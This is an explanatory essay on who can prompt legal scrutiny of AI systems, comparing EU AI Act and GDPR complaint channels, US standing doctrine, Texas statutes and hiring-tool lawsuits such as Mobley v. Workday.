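# Who should be able to trigger scrutiny of an AI system's behavior

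## What does it mean to trigger scrutiny of an AI system, and who can do it?

Scrutiny of an AI system is an examination by someone who can demand answers or evidence from the company or public body that built or runs it. A trigger is an act that starts such an examination, such as a complaint, a lawsuit, a researcher's report of a flaw, or an official's decision to open a case. Laws differ considerably on who can trigger scrutiny and what must happen next. The European Union's AI Act lets almost anyone complain but gives the complainant little control over what follows. American law relies more on lawsuits and on state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers.

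An applicant for an office job might be rejected within the hour because software ranked her application too low for the recruiter to reach. She might not know that the software exists. Two job applicants made a similar complaint on January 20, 2026, when they filed a class action in a California court against the hiring platform Eightfold AI on behalf of everyone in their position. The company's software rates an applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). The plaintiffs say that these ratings are consumer reports, the legal category that covers background checks, so the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act entitled them to know about the reports, read them and dispute them. One plaintiff, quoted by HR Dive, felt that "an unseen force is stopping me from being fairly considered". Eightfold disputes the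 plaintiffs' account. Its spokesperson said in Tech Brew's *A job seeker lawsuit could change AI hiring* (2026) that the tool uses data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide, and that the company does not scrape social media.

If the woman did come to suspect a tool, she could try to get it examined by suing, if a statute lets her, or by writing to a regulator. In the EU, her neighbour could also write to a regulator, even without having applied for anything. A researcher could send the employer pairs of near-identical applications and compare the results. A regulator or an attorney general could open a case without having heard from any of them.

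### From a report to compelled evidence

The word "complaint" covers five separate things: somebody receives a report, somebody has to answer it, somebody has to investigate, the investigator can force the company to hand over evidence, and the complainant can challenge a decision to do nothing. A legislature can provide for the first without any of the others, and the AI Act comes close to doing so.

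The easiest right to grant is the right to have a complaint received. Anyone, whether a person or an organisation, with grounds to think that someone has infringed the EU's AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act against AI systems. The complainant need not have suffered any harm. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls such complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. But complainants need to know where to send them, and as of April 2026 the Commission listed a national contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them still provisional.

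Some complaints go instead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The office also directly supervises certain AI systems, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms. Its public form does not accept complaints about the general-purpose models themselves. Those go through a separate channel, open only to companies that build products on someone else's model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

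People who complain about an AI system may not get a substantive answer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, a person who complains to the AI Office gets a reference number, and a message if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit. The Commission does not promise a decision there or set a deadline. People who work with AI providers can use a separate whistleblower tool with set response times. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that they receive confirmation within seven working days, notice within fourteen of whether the Office has jurisdiction, and feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

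A complaint does not oblige anyone to investigate either. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work, so an official may read a complaint, weigh it against others and put it aside. The Act gives more power to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, when a system is "high-risk". That category covers certain sensitive uses, including some in employment. If the system's documentation does not settle whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body may make a reasoned request for a technical test, and under *Article 77* the market surveillance authority "shall organise the testing" within a reasonable time. These bodies can therefore require an investigation in such cases, while a rejected applicant has only the right to complain.

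Only the authorities can compel evidence. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data sets. They can get the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system conforms to the Act, and only after they have exhausted the tests and audits that the documents and data allow, or found them insufficient. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand information, obtain access to the model for its own evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential, and a woman whose complaint led to a full examination of the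 hiring tool would have no right under Article 74 to read the results.

She would also have to wait, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). If someone complains in December 2026 that a hiring tool breaks those rules, the company will not yet have a duty to follow them.

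The AI Act's article on complaints gives people no right to challenge an authority's inaction. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, offers a model for such a right: people can take a data protection authority to court if it does not handle their complaint or gives them no news for three months. If an authority ignores a complaint under the AI Act, the person who made it would have to rely on whatever national administrative law offers. She could not sue the company under the Act instead, because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, the Act has no private right of action, which would let individuals sue over a breach.

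The Eightfold plaintiffs sued, so they do not have to persuade any official to take an interest. Once they have filed and served the lawsuit, the company must respond or risk losing by default. If the case survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand documents and sworn testimony under the court's authority, and if the judge dismisses it, they can appeal. To sue, they need a lawyer, standing (the legal entitlement to bring this claim), and a way to find out about the tool in the first place.

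### The five groups

The people who might trigger scrutiny differ both in what they can see and in what they can compel. Affected individuals are those harmed by an output or decision, whether or not they used the system. They know the result in their own case but seldom know much about how it came about, and they can compel evidence only by suing. Any user or member of the public can see what the system shows its users and what the press reports, but cannot compel anything. Outside researchers can query a system thousands of times and find patterns that no single case would reveal, but they depend on whatever access the product or its developer allows. Agencies see what complainants, companies and their own inspectors bring them, and can compel documents, data and sometimes code within the limits of their statutes. Attorneys general see consumer complaints from many industries, and can usually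 order a company to produce documents and answer questions before filing a lawsuit.

Employees and the companies themselves often know more than all of these. For this reason, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblower protections among the key tools for transparency, and California now requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

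The table sets the five groups against the five steps, under EU and US law as of December 2026.

| Group | Report received | Answer | Investigation | Compelled evidence | Challenge to inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected individuals | Yes | Little from an authority; a defendant must respond | The authority decides; a lawsuit goes before a court | Only through a lawsuit | Appeal in a lawsuit; none in the AI Act |
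| Users and the public | Yes; in the EU without showing harm | Little | The authority decides | No | None in the AI Act |
| Outside researchers | Yes, like any member of the public | Up to the developer or authority | Up to the developer or authority | No | None in the AI Act |
| Agencies | Need no report | Can demand one | Decide for themselves | Yes, within their statutes | Not needed |
| Attorneys general | Need no report | Can demand one | Decide for themselves | Yes, usually before suing | Not needed |

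### Police patrols and fire alarms

The upper rows of the table describe people who can alert an investigator, and the lower rows describe investigators who can look for problems themselves. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) named these two arrangements in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which examined how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, holding hearings and sending people into the field. In a "fire alarm", it sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, those rules include access to information, standing to challenge agency decisions in court, and help for people who want to act together.

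McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms because they assumed that members of Congress want to be re-elected and so seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol spends most of its effort on matters that no voter objects to. An alarm brings in only grievances that constituents already have, and members can take credit for responding while interest groups bear most of the cost of monitoring. *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a summary on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, adds that legislators often state a law's goals so vaguely that nobody can tell a violation from ordinary practice until someone affected objects. On this view, Congress had chosen the form of oversight that suited it, rather than neglecting oversight as its critics charged, and the agencies remained accountable.

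Kamarck (2016), in *Congressional Oversight*, accepts the point about incentives but is much less happy with the result. She cites a count showing that oversight hearings fell from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the same months of 1997, and argues that Congress has lost both the will and the capacity to find problems before they become crises. She also uses "fire alarm" more loosely, for a scandal that takes Congress by surprise, whereas McCubbins and Schwartz meant a system that Congress had built on purpose. The stricter sense is the useful one for AI. To build such a system, a legislature has to do more than wait for scandals; it has to give people information, standing and somebody who must respond.

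The theory needs some care when applied to public authorities overseeing companies. The incentives seem similar, since inspecting hiring software costs money and is unlikely to win many votes. But the theory also assumes that the people affected will notice a problem, and that assumption holds less well here. An interest group that follows an agency for a living will notice when the agency changes a rule to the group's disadvantage, whereas a rejected job applicant notices only the rejection unless someone tells her about the software, as New York City's hiring law requires employers to do.

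Patrols also miss some problems. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that companies that build and run AI systems may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and must rely entirely on the people affected to report them. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in a running service, which are very different from an unfair rejection. But if companies with full access to their own logs rely on people to report more than a third of their faults, an outside inspector with occasional access will probably rely on such reports even more.

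Older regulators mix complaint-based and risk-based methods. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across industries, classifies the US Food and Drug Administration's audits of clinical trials as complaint-based, one of its medical-device audit programs as risk-based, and its surveillance of drugs already on sale as both.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Any arrangement for triggering scrutiny can go wrong in two ways. A missed failure is one that nobody able to act ever examines, either because no report reached them (under-reporting, which researchers have measured in older complaint systems) or because they set the report aside. A false alarm is a report that takes up investigators' time but reveals no failure or breach. It can be made in good faith, as when a woman turned down for a job blames the software but the job went to a stronger candidate.

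Making complaints easier tends to reduce the first error and increase the second, and how easy they should be depends on how many cases the investigators can handle. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 complaints a year about hiring tools, has the staff to investigate 50, and 100 of the complaints are sound, each pointing to a separate, real failure. If it picks complaints at random, it will find about 5 of the failures. Now suppose it accepts only complaints with documentary proof of harm, and this rule turns away 800 of the 900 false alarms and 40 of the 100 sound complaints. Of the 160 that remain, 60 are sound, so 50 random investigations will find about 19 failures.

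The rule has nearly quadrupled the yield, but this channel can no longer find 40 of the failures, however many investigators the authority later hires. With enough staff to investigate all 1,000 complaints, the authority would find 60 failures under the rule and 100 without it. The 40 missed failures are unlikely to be a random sample. Most will be cases in which the victim could not see enough of the system to prove anything, like the applicant who never learned that software had scored her.

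Some changes can reduce one error without increasing the other. If employers told applicants that a tool had scored them and showed them the data behind the score, some people who don't know they can complain would do so, and others would see that they had no case. The Eightfold plaintiffs argue that American law has required roughly this of consumer reports for decades.

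## What can people harmed by an AI system set in motion themselves?

People harmed by an AI system can write to an authority, ask the company for an explanation, let an organisation complain for them, or sue. Suing is the only way they can compel evidence themselves. In US federal court, a plaintiff must first show standing, and the Supreme Court's definition of standing makes suing difficult for anyone scored by software without knowing it.

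### Injury, causation and redress

The US Constitution confines federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", and judges have drawn three conditions from those words. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and actual or imminent. The defendant must likely have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. Disputes about personal data are usually decided by whether the injury is concrete.

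In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a "people search engine" that was marketed to employers, among others. Its profile described him as a fairly affluent married father in his fifties with a job and a graduate degree, and he said all of this was wrong. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets a person recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving any loss. An appeals court thought Robins had standing to sue because Spokeo had violated his own rights and not just other people's. The U.S. Supreme Court said this made the injury personal but not necessarily concrete, meaning real rather than abstract, and sent the case back without deciding whether he had standing. It said a "bare procedural violation" was not enough, since a company can break a rule and still publish accurate information, or publish an error as harmless as a wrong zip code.

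Lower courts struggled to apply this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), one appeals court held that printing ten digits of a customer's credit card number on a receipt was not a concrete harm, and another held that printing sixteen digits was.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) set a stricter limit on who can sue in federal court. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched a name on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of an alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent letters about a possible match, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million,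 which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court divided the class by a vote of five to four. TransUnion had sent businesses the credit reports of 1,853 members during the seven months that the case covered. Those members could sue, because telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation, a harm that American courts have long recognised. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent their reports to any potential creditor in that period. The majority compared their alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. These members could not recover damages, even though both sides assumed for the purposes of the case that TransUnion had broken the law in handling their files.

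The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might send out the alerts at any time. The majority answered that an imminent and substantial risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction (a court order to stop or change a practice), but cannot by itself support a claim for damages. It added that nobody had shown that these people knew about the alerts, so many of them would "first learn that they were 'injured'" when a cheque arrived.

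The dissenters disagreed. Justice Thomas pointed out that TransUnion had sent false alerts about nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough. Justice Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. In their view, Congress had already decided that these errors deserved a remedy, and judges had no good reason to overrule it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, similarly complains in *Article III Standing* that the two decisions cast doubt on whether Congress can still create privacy rights that people can enforce in federal court.

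### A score that nobody has used

Suppose a vendor's hiring software gives an applicant a low score based on false information. Her position in federal court depends on what happened to the score afterward.

While the score stays in the vendor's database, she is like the 6,332 and cannot get damages, no matter how wrong the score is or which statute the vendor broke in producing it. She could ask for an injunction, but she would have to show that an employer was likely to receive the score soon, which is hard without knowing who the vendor's customers are.

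Sending the score to an employer may not be enough either. The closest precedent is the Fourth Circuit's *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc.* (2024). When Marco Fernandez applied to rent an apartment, the property's managers received a tenant screening report that wrongly linked him to the same Treasury list. The court held that a misleading report damages a reputation only if somebody reads and understands it. It found no evidence that anyone had, so Fernandez lacked standing on that claim.

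This reasoning doesn't fit hiring software well. A program can rank an applicant 400th on a list when the recruiter reads only the first 50, so no one reads or understands her score. If she models her claim on defamation, it might fail for the same reason as Fernandez's. She would probably do better to plead that she lost a chance at the job, which is a tangible loss whether or not anyone read the score. But she would then have to show that the score kept her application from reaching the recruiter, and the records that would settle this belong to the employer and the vendor.

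The constitutional limit binds only federal courts, so someone without standing there may still be able to bring the claim in a state court, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Justice Thomas suggested in a footnote to his dissent that TransUnion's victory might therefore do the company little good, because consumers could bring the same kind of class action in state court and the company could not move it to a federal court. This matters for AI cases too, because the applicants who sued Eightfold over its hiring scores filed in California under the same federal statute as Robins and Ramirez.

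### When a broken rule is enough

Some states let people sue over a legal violation even if they suffered no other loss. The best-known example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company that collects fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans to tell people so in writing, say why and for how long, and get a written release. Any "aggrieved" person may sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for their actual losses if those are larger.

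In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held unanimously that a person can be "aggrieved" under the state's biometric privacy law without alleging that anyone stole or misused their data. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass, and his mother said it had neither given the family the required written notice nor obtained the required release. The law gave people control over their biometric data, and a company that ignored the procedure took that control away. Waiting for misuse would defeat the law's purpose, since a thumbprint can't be replaced the way a card number can.

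The Act has affected AI products. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims that its photo-tagging feature had used face recognition on Illinois users without their consent, and no user had to prove financial loss. But liability can far exceed any harm. In 2023 the same court held that each unlawful finger scan gives rise to a new claim. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. The Act covers only biometrics, so a job applicant cannot use it to challenge software that scored her résumé.

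California took the opposite approach in SB 243, its 2025 law on companion chatbots, which it passed after several families had sued chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must keep a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Only a person who has suffered an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. She can seek an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. By writing the federal courts' phrase "injury in fact" into the statute, the legislature required an injury even in state courts, where the federal Constitution does not demand one.

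In California, a parent who notices that the reminders never appear cannot sue over that alone. She could under a law like Illinois's, and a court might then examine the product before a child was harmed. California's law protects companies from lawsuits over missing reminders that affected nobody, but it leaves it to officials to act on early warnings like hers.

Outside these special statutes, people can often turn to the general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which every state has. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, report that these laws generally let consumers sue, and many add lawyers' fees or minimum damages to make small claims worth bringing. But five states do not let winning consumers recover their lawyers' fees, two make losing consumers pay the defendant's, and Mississippi has added so many restrictions that the right to sue barely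 exists. Legislatures are also debating whether new AI laws should let individuals sue or leave enforcement to attorneys general.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley brought a major American lawsuit over AI hiring tools without having seen a score or any of the code behind them. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's system and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

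The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him file another, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the new one to proceed. At this stage a plaintiff needs only to allege facts that make the claim plausible. Mobley alleged that he was qualified for the jobs and had been rejected every time. He also described a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, suggesting that no person had read his application. The judge thought that these allegations, together with those of bias in the tools, supported an inference that software was screening him out for reasons other than his qualifications.

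Mobley's case also depended on two legal theories. The first was disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. This theory did not require him to show that Workday meant to discriminate, and the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley also needed a legal basis for holding a software vendor liable for its customers' hiring. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court rejected his argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces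 these laws, had supported the agent theory. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the judge wanted to avoid a loophole that would leave nobody liable for the software's decisions.

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which resembles a class action except that people have to opt in (Holland & Knight, 2025). By then, four more plaintiffs over 40 had joined. They said employers had rejected nearly all of the hundreds of applications they had made through Workday, without an interview. The order let Mobley notify other applicants in the same position, but Workday could still argue, after further exchange of evidence, that the applicants' situations differ too much for a joint case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go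 Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this kind of certification as a low bar. Mobley met it by alleging one unified policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, and that "hundreds of millions" of people might need notice of the case. In July 2025 the judge also ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. No applicant could have compiled that list, and it is probably the clearest example so far of information that a lawsuit can force a company to disclose but a complaint cannot.

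Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to opt in, according to Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Workday was still trying to end the case that February, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the charitable arm of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, asked to file a brief defending disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. In June, Judge Lin also let newer claims under California law go ahead, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit Against Workday's AI* (2026). By then, more than three years after Mobley first sued, the court had ruled on who may bring which claims but not on whether the tools discriminate.

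Mobley's success also depended on having been rejected an unusual number of times. If a qualified applicant has a 5 percent chance of passing the first screening each time, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is about 0.6 percent, which is low enough to call for an explanation. A single rejection has a 95 percent chance of happening anyway, and most people who lose one job or one loan to a faulty system will never have a pattern to show a judge. Even 100 rejections are weak evidence if the true chance of passing is lower. At 2 percent per application, about 13 in 100 applicants would be rejected all 100 times by fair software.

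### Finding out that AI was involved

People harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Ramirez found out about the alert because a car salesman told him why the sale had fallen through, and Robins's complaint did not explain how he had come across his profile. Mobley at least knew that he was applying through Workday. Someone who uploads a résumé to an employer's own website may not know which vendor, if any, will process it.

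The EU's AI Act tries to reduce this ignorance. Employers and others who use high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so. Article 86 also gives a person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision relied on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure.

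EU data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind some decisions. That right mainly covers solely automated decisions, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the final choice with the system's help, as recruiters usually do, but only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

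The date when Article 86 takes effect has become uncertain. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the high-risk rules for hiring now start only in December 2027, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that those for some other systems start on August 2, 2028. An applicant could argue that her right took effect on schedule because Article 86 is outside the high-risk chapter, in a section on remedies within the Act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance. An employer could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems means little until the rules that define and govern those systems apply. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, she can safely rely on the right only from December 2, 2027.

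Even then, an explanation is of limited use. It comes from the employer, which may understand little of the vendor's software. It covers only one decision, so she may learn from it that the system misread her employment history, but she will not learn that the system ranks women or older people lower on average. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply. An explanation would help most with errors that a person can recognise in her own case, which are also the errors she could most easily describe in a complaint.

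### Organisations that complain for others

An organisation can collect many such cases and pay for the lawyers. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person may authorise a non-profit body to complain or go to court on their behalf, if it has public-interest aims and works in data protection. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, brought a complaint of this kind in 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons. Holmen did not have to pay for the complaint, but he had to discover the problem himself, which he did by asking ChatGPT who he was.

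Article 80 also allows each EU country to let such bodies act without anyone's authorisation, and some countries do. In a case that Germany's federation of consumer organisations brought against Meta, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the organisation need not identify any individual victim and can instead point to a category of people whose rights the practice affects. An organisation in a country that allows this could therefore challenge a hiring tool before any applicant had noticed it. A separate EU directive on representative actions also lets approved bodies sue over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers collectively, but a job seeker is probably not a consumer for that purpose.

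The United Kingdom has a more selective procedure, the super-complaint. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, consumer bodies designated by the government, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can tell the Competition and Markets Authority that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, saying whether it will act and how. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar channel to Ofcom, the communications regulator. An organisation must show that it represents users or the public, is independent of the companies and has relevant expertise. Once Ofcom has accepted the organisation as eligible, it also has 90 days to respond.

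These complaints have mainly concerned markets that had nothing to do with AI, but one case shows how an organization can find harm that is hidden from the individuals affected. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies in five markets, including insurance and broadband, were charging loyal customers about £4 billion a year more than new ones. A customer's bill did not show what a new customer would pay, but Citizens Advice could compare the prices. The authority largely agreed that December, and from 2022 the financial regulator banned home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than new ones.

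So an organisation can make up for what individuals don't know if it can gather the evidence from outside. Insurers give a price to anyone who asks for a quote, but employers do not publish their applicants' scores, and neither Article 80 nor the super-complaint rules let an organisation demand them. It would have to rely on tips from applicants, tests by researchers, or a regulator with the power to investigate. The burden of complaining also shifts to a small number of groups with limited budgets, which will choose the cases that seem most winnable or most important to them. And neither super-complaint channel suits a British job applicant, since one protects consumers and the other covers online services such as social media and search.

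### Should a person have to show harm?

There are good reasons to reserve lawsuits for people who have suffered harm. They can give a court dates, documents and a particular decision to examine, and their own loss gives them a reason to see the case through. The majority in *TransUnion* made this point with Justice Scalia's question, "What's it to you?" It imagined a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if Congress offers them both a cash award. Otherwise Congress could let every American collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere, and private lawyers, who do not answer to voters, would decide how aggressively to enforce the law. The sums in the White Castle case suggest that the worry about idle claims has some basis.

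The rule works much less well when harm is spread thinly over many people. Suppose 100,000 qualified people over 40 apply through a hiring tool. Fair software would give 10 percent of them an interview, but this tool gives one to only 8 percent. As a result, 2,000 people miss out on an interview, but 92,000 are rejected, and each of them knows at most that she has about a 2 percent chance of being one of the 2,000. Disparate-impact law partly solves this by accepting statistics about the whole group as proof, but somebody first has to obtain the statistics, and a person who sees only a 2 percent chance that she was harmed has little reason to try.

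Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, found that in 43 cases of people challenging AI systems, individuals usually acted when they had suffered a tangible loss themselves, while public-interest groups took up harms that were diffuse or hard to attribute to anyone. The researchers chose the cases for variety, so their findings don't show how often someone takes up diffuse harms. But if groups are the ones who act on such harms, a rule that excludes groups will leave many of them unexamined. American federal courts come close to such a rule. An association can sue on behalf of members who have standing themselves, but the Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about abortion pills, that an association cannot create its own standing by spending money to investigate and oppose what it dislikes.

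Most of the objections in *TransUnion*, however, are to uninjured people collecting damages and taking enforcement decisions away from officials. These objections are much weaker against a complaint to a regulator, because the complainant receives no money and the regulator still decides whether to act. A legislature could therefore require anyone seeking compensation to show an injury and still let the woman's neighbour, or a campaign group, ask an authority to look at the tool.

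## What changes when anyone may complain?

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets people complain without showing harm, so a neighbour, a campaign group, a trade union or a rival vendor could use it. The Act does not define the "grounds to consider" that a complainant needs, but the phrase presumably calls for some fact that points to a breach rather than proof of one. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which keeps this wording.

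### What the authority owes the complainant

Authorities must take complaints "into account" in accordance with Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products such as toys and machinery. Under that law, authorities decide what to inspect according to risk. They must consider the product's hazards, the company's operations, its record of breaches, any risk profile from customs, and a fifth category that combines complaints with tips from other authorities, companies and the media. Fifty complaints about one hiring tool would probably move it up the inspection list but wouldn't guarantee an inspection.

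According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authorities also handle complaints under "dedicated procedures" that they set themselves. One country could promise a reply within a month while another promised nothing, and both would comply with the Act.

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority only about the processing of their own personal data. But the authority must handle the complaint, investigate it as far as is appropriate, and tell them about its progress and outcome. Article 78 lets them go to court if the authority fails to act or makes a binding decision they disagree with, such as rejecting the complaint.

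The EU's Court of Justice has read these articles strictly, so a data subject can insist on a proper examination of her complaint. In December 2023, in cases about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. It rejected the view that an authority need only read and answer a complaint, as it would a petition. In September 2024 the court added that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or another corrective measure, so the data subject cannot insist on a penalty.

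A Swedish case shows what the right to go to court can achieve. In January 2019 the privacy group Noyb complained that Spotify had not given a user full access to his data. After more than three years without a decision, Noyb sued the Swedish data protection authority. A Stockholm court ruled in November 2022 that the complainant could demand a decision, and in June 2023 the authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The dispute did not concern AI, and even this successful complaint took more than four years.

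Legislators considered putting a similar right into the AI Act. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 gave people affected by an AI system the right to complain, required authorities to report back to them, and let them take an authority to court. The final text extended the right to everyone and dropped the other two provisions. In the Act's preamble, *Recital 170* offers the justification that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights an AI system has adversely affected.

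That is partly true for a rejected job applicant. Hiring software nearly always processes personal data, so she can complain under both laws. An authority would have to investigate her GDPR complaint, and her AI Act complaint could raise matters that data protection law covers less directly, such as how the vendor tested the tool or whether a recruiter can overrule it. If the software never processed the neighbour's data, he can't use Article 77. He can complain only under the AI Act, and no court will review the authority's failure to respond. People in his position gain the most from the open complaint right, but they have the least control over what happens after they complain.

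### Complaint channels in the member states

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's April 2026 list had entries for eight countries, which had chosen different kinds of bodies. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia named communications regulators, Latvia a consumer protection centre, Luxembourg its data protection commission and Italy its cybersecurity agency. Spain named a new agency for AI, and Ireland a government minister. France, Germany and Poland had no entry.

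The list is only a rough guide to where people can complain. It probably understates what governments have done, since the entries for Denmark and Finland were also blank although both countries had already passed laws assigning these powers. But a country can also name a contact point before it has a complaint form, a written procedure or staff who understand hiring software.

Such a channel would already have some use. The high-risk rules for hiring do not apply until December 2027, but the Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. One is using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. If an employer uses video interview software that the vendor advertises as reading candidates' emotions, anyone who sees the advertising has grounds to complain now.

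### Texas

Two American states also invite the public to report AI systems. Texas did so in two laws, but a job applicant might find that neither helps her.

The first law concerns the government's own use of AI. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* (2025) requires the state attorney general to set up a web page where "a person" can complain about an AI system. The law's examples are broad, and include a system that unlawfully infringes the person's constitutional rights or "financial livelihood", and one that causes unlawful harm, whether or not the complainant was the victim. The attorney general must send the complaint to the state's Department of Information Resources, and the complainant may ask that department for an explanation. The attorney general must also review the complaint and decide whether to seek an injunction. As written, this duty is stronger than the one in Article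 85.

However, the duty covers much less than the web page does. The attorney general can act only on violations of the same law, which regulates state agencies, local governments and their vendors. A vendor that breaks the rules gets two successive periods of about 30 days to fix the violation before an agency can cancel its contract. A woman can use the web page to complain about a private employer's hiring tool, but this law gives the attorney general nothing to enforce against the employer.

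The second law does apply to private companies, and gives the attorney general almost exclusive authority to enforce it. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a "consumer" can complain online about breaches of rules that took effect on January 1, 2026. The attorney general may then order the company to describe the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, and to produce other relevant documents. The section grants this power only "if the attorney general receives a complaint" through the website, although other Texas statutes may allow similar demands without one.

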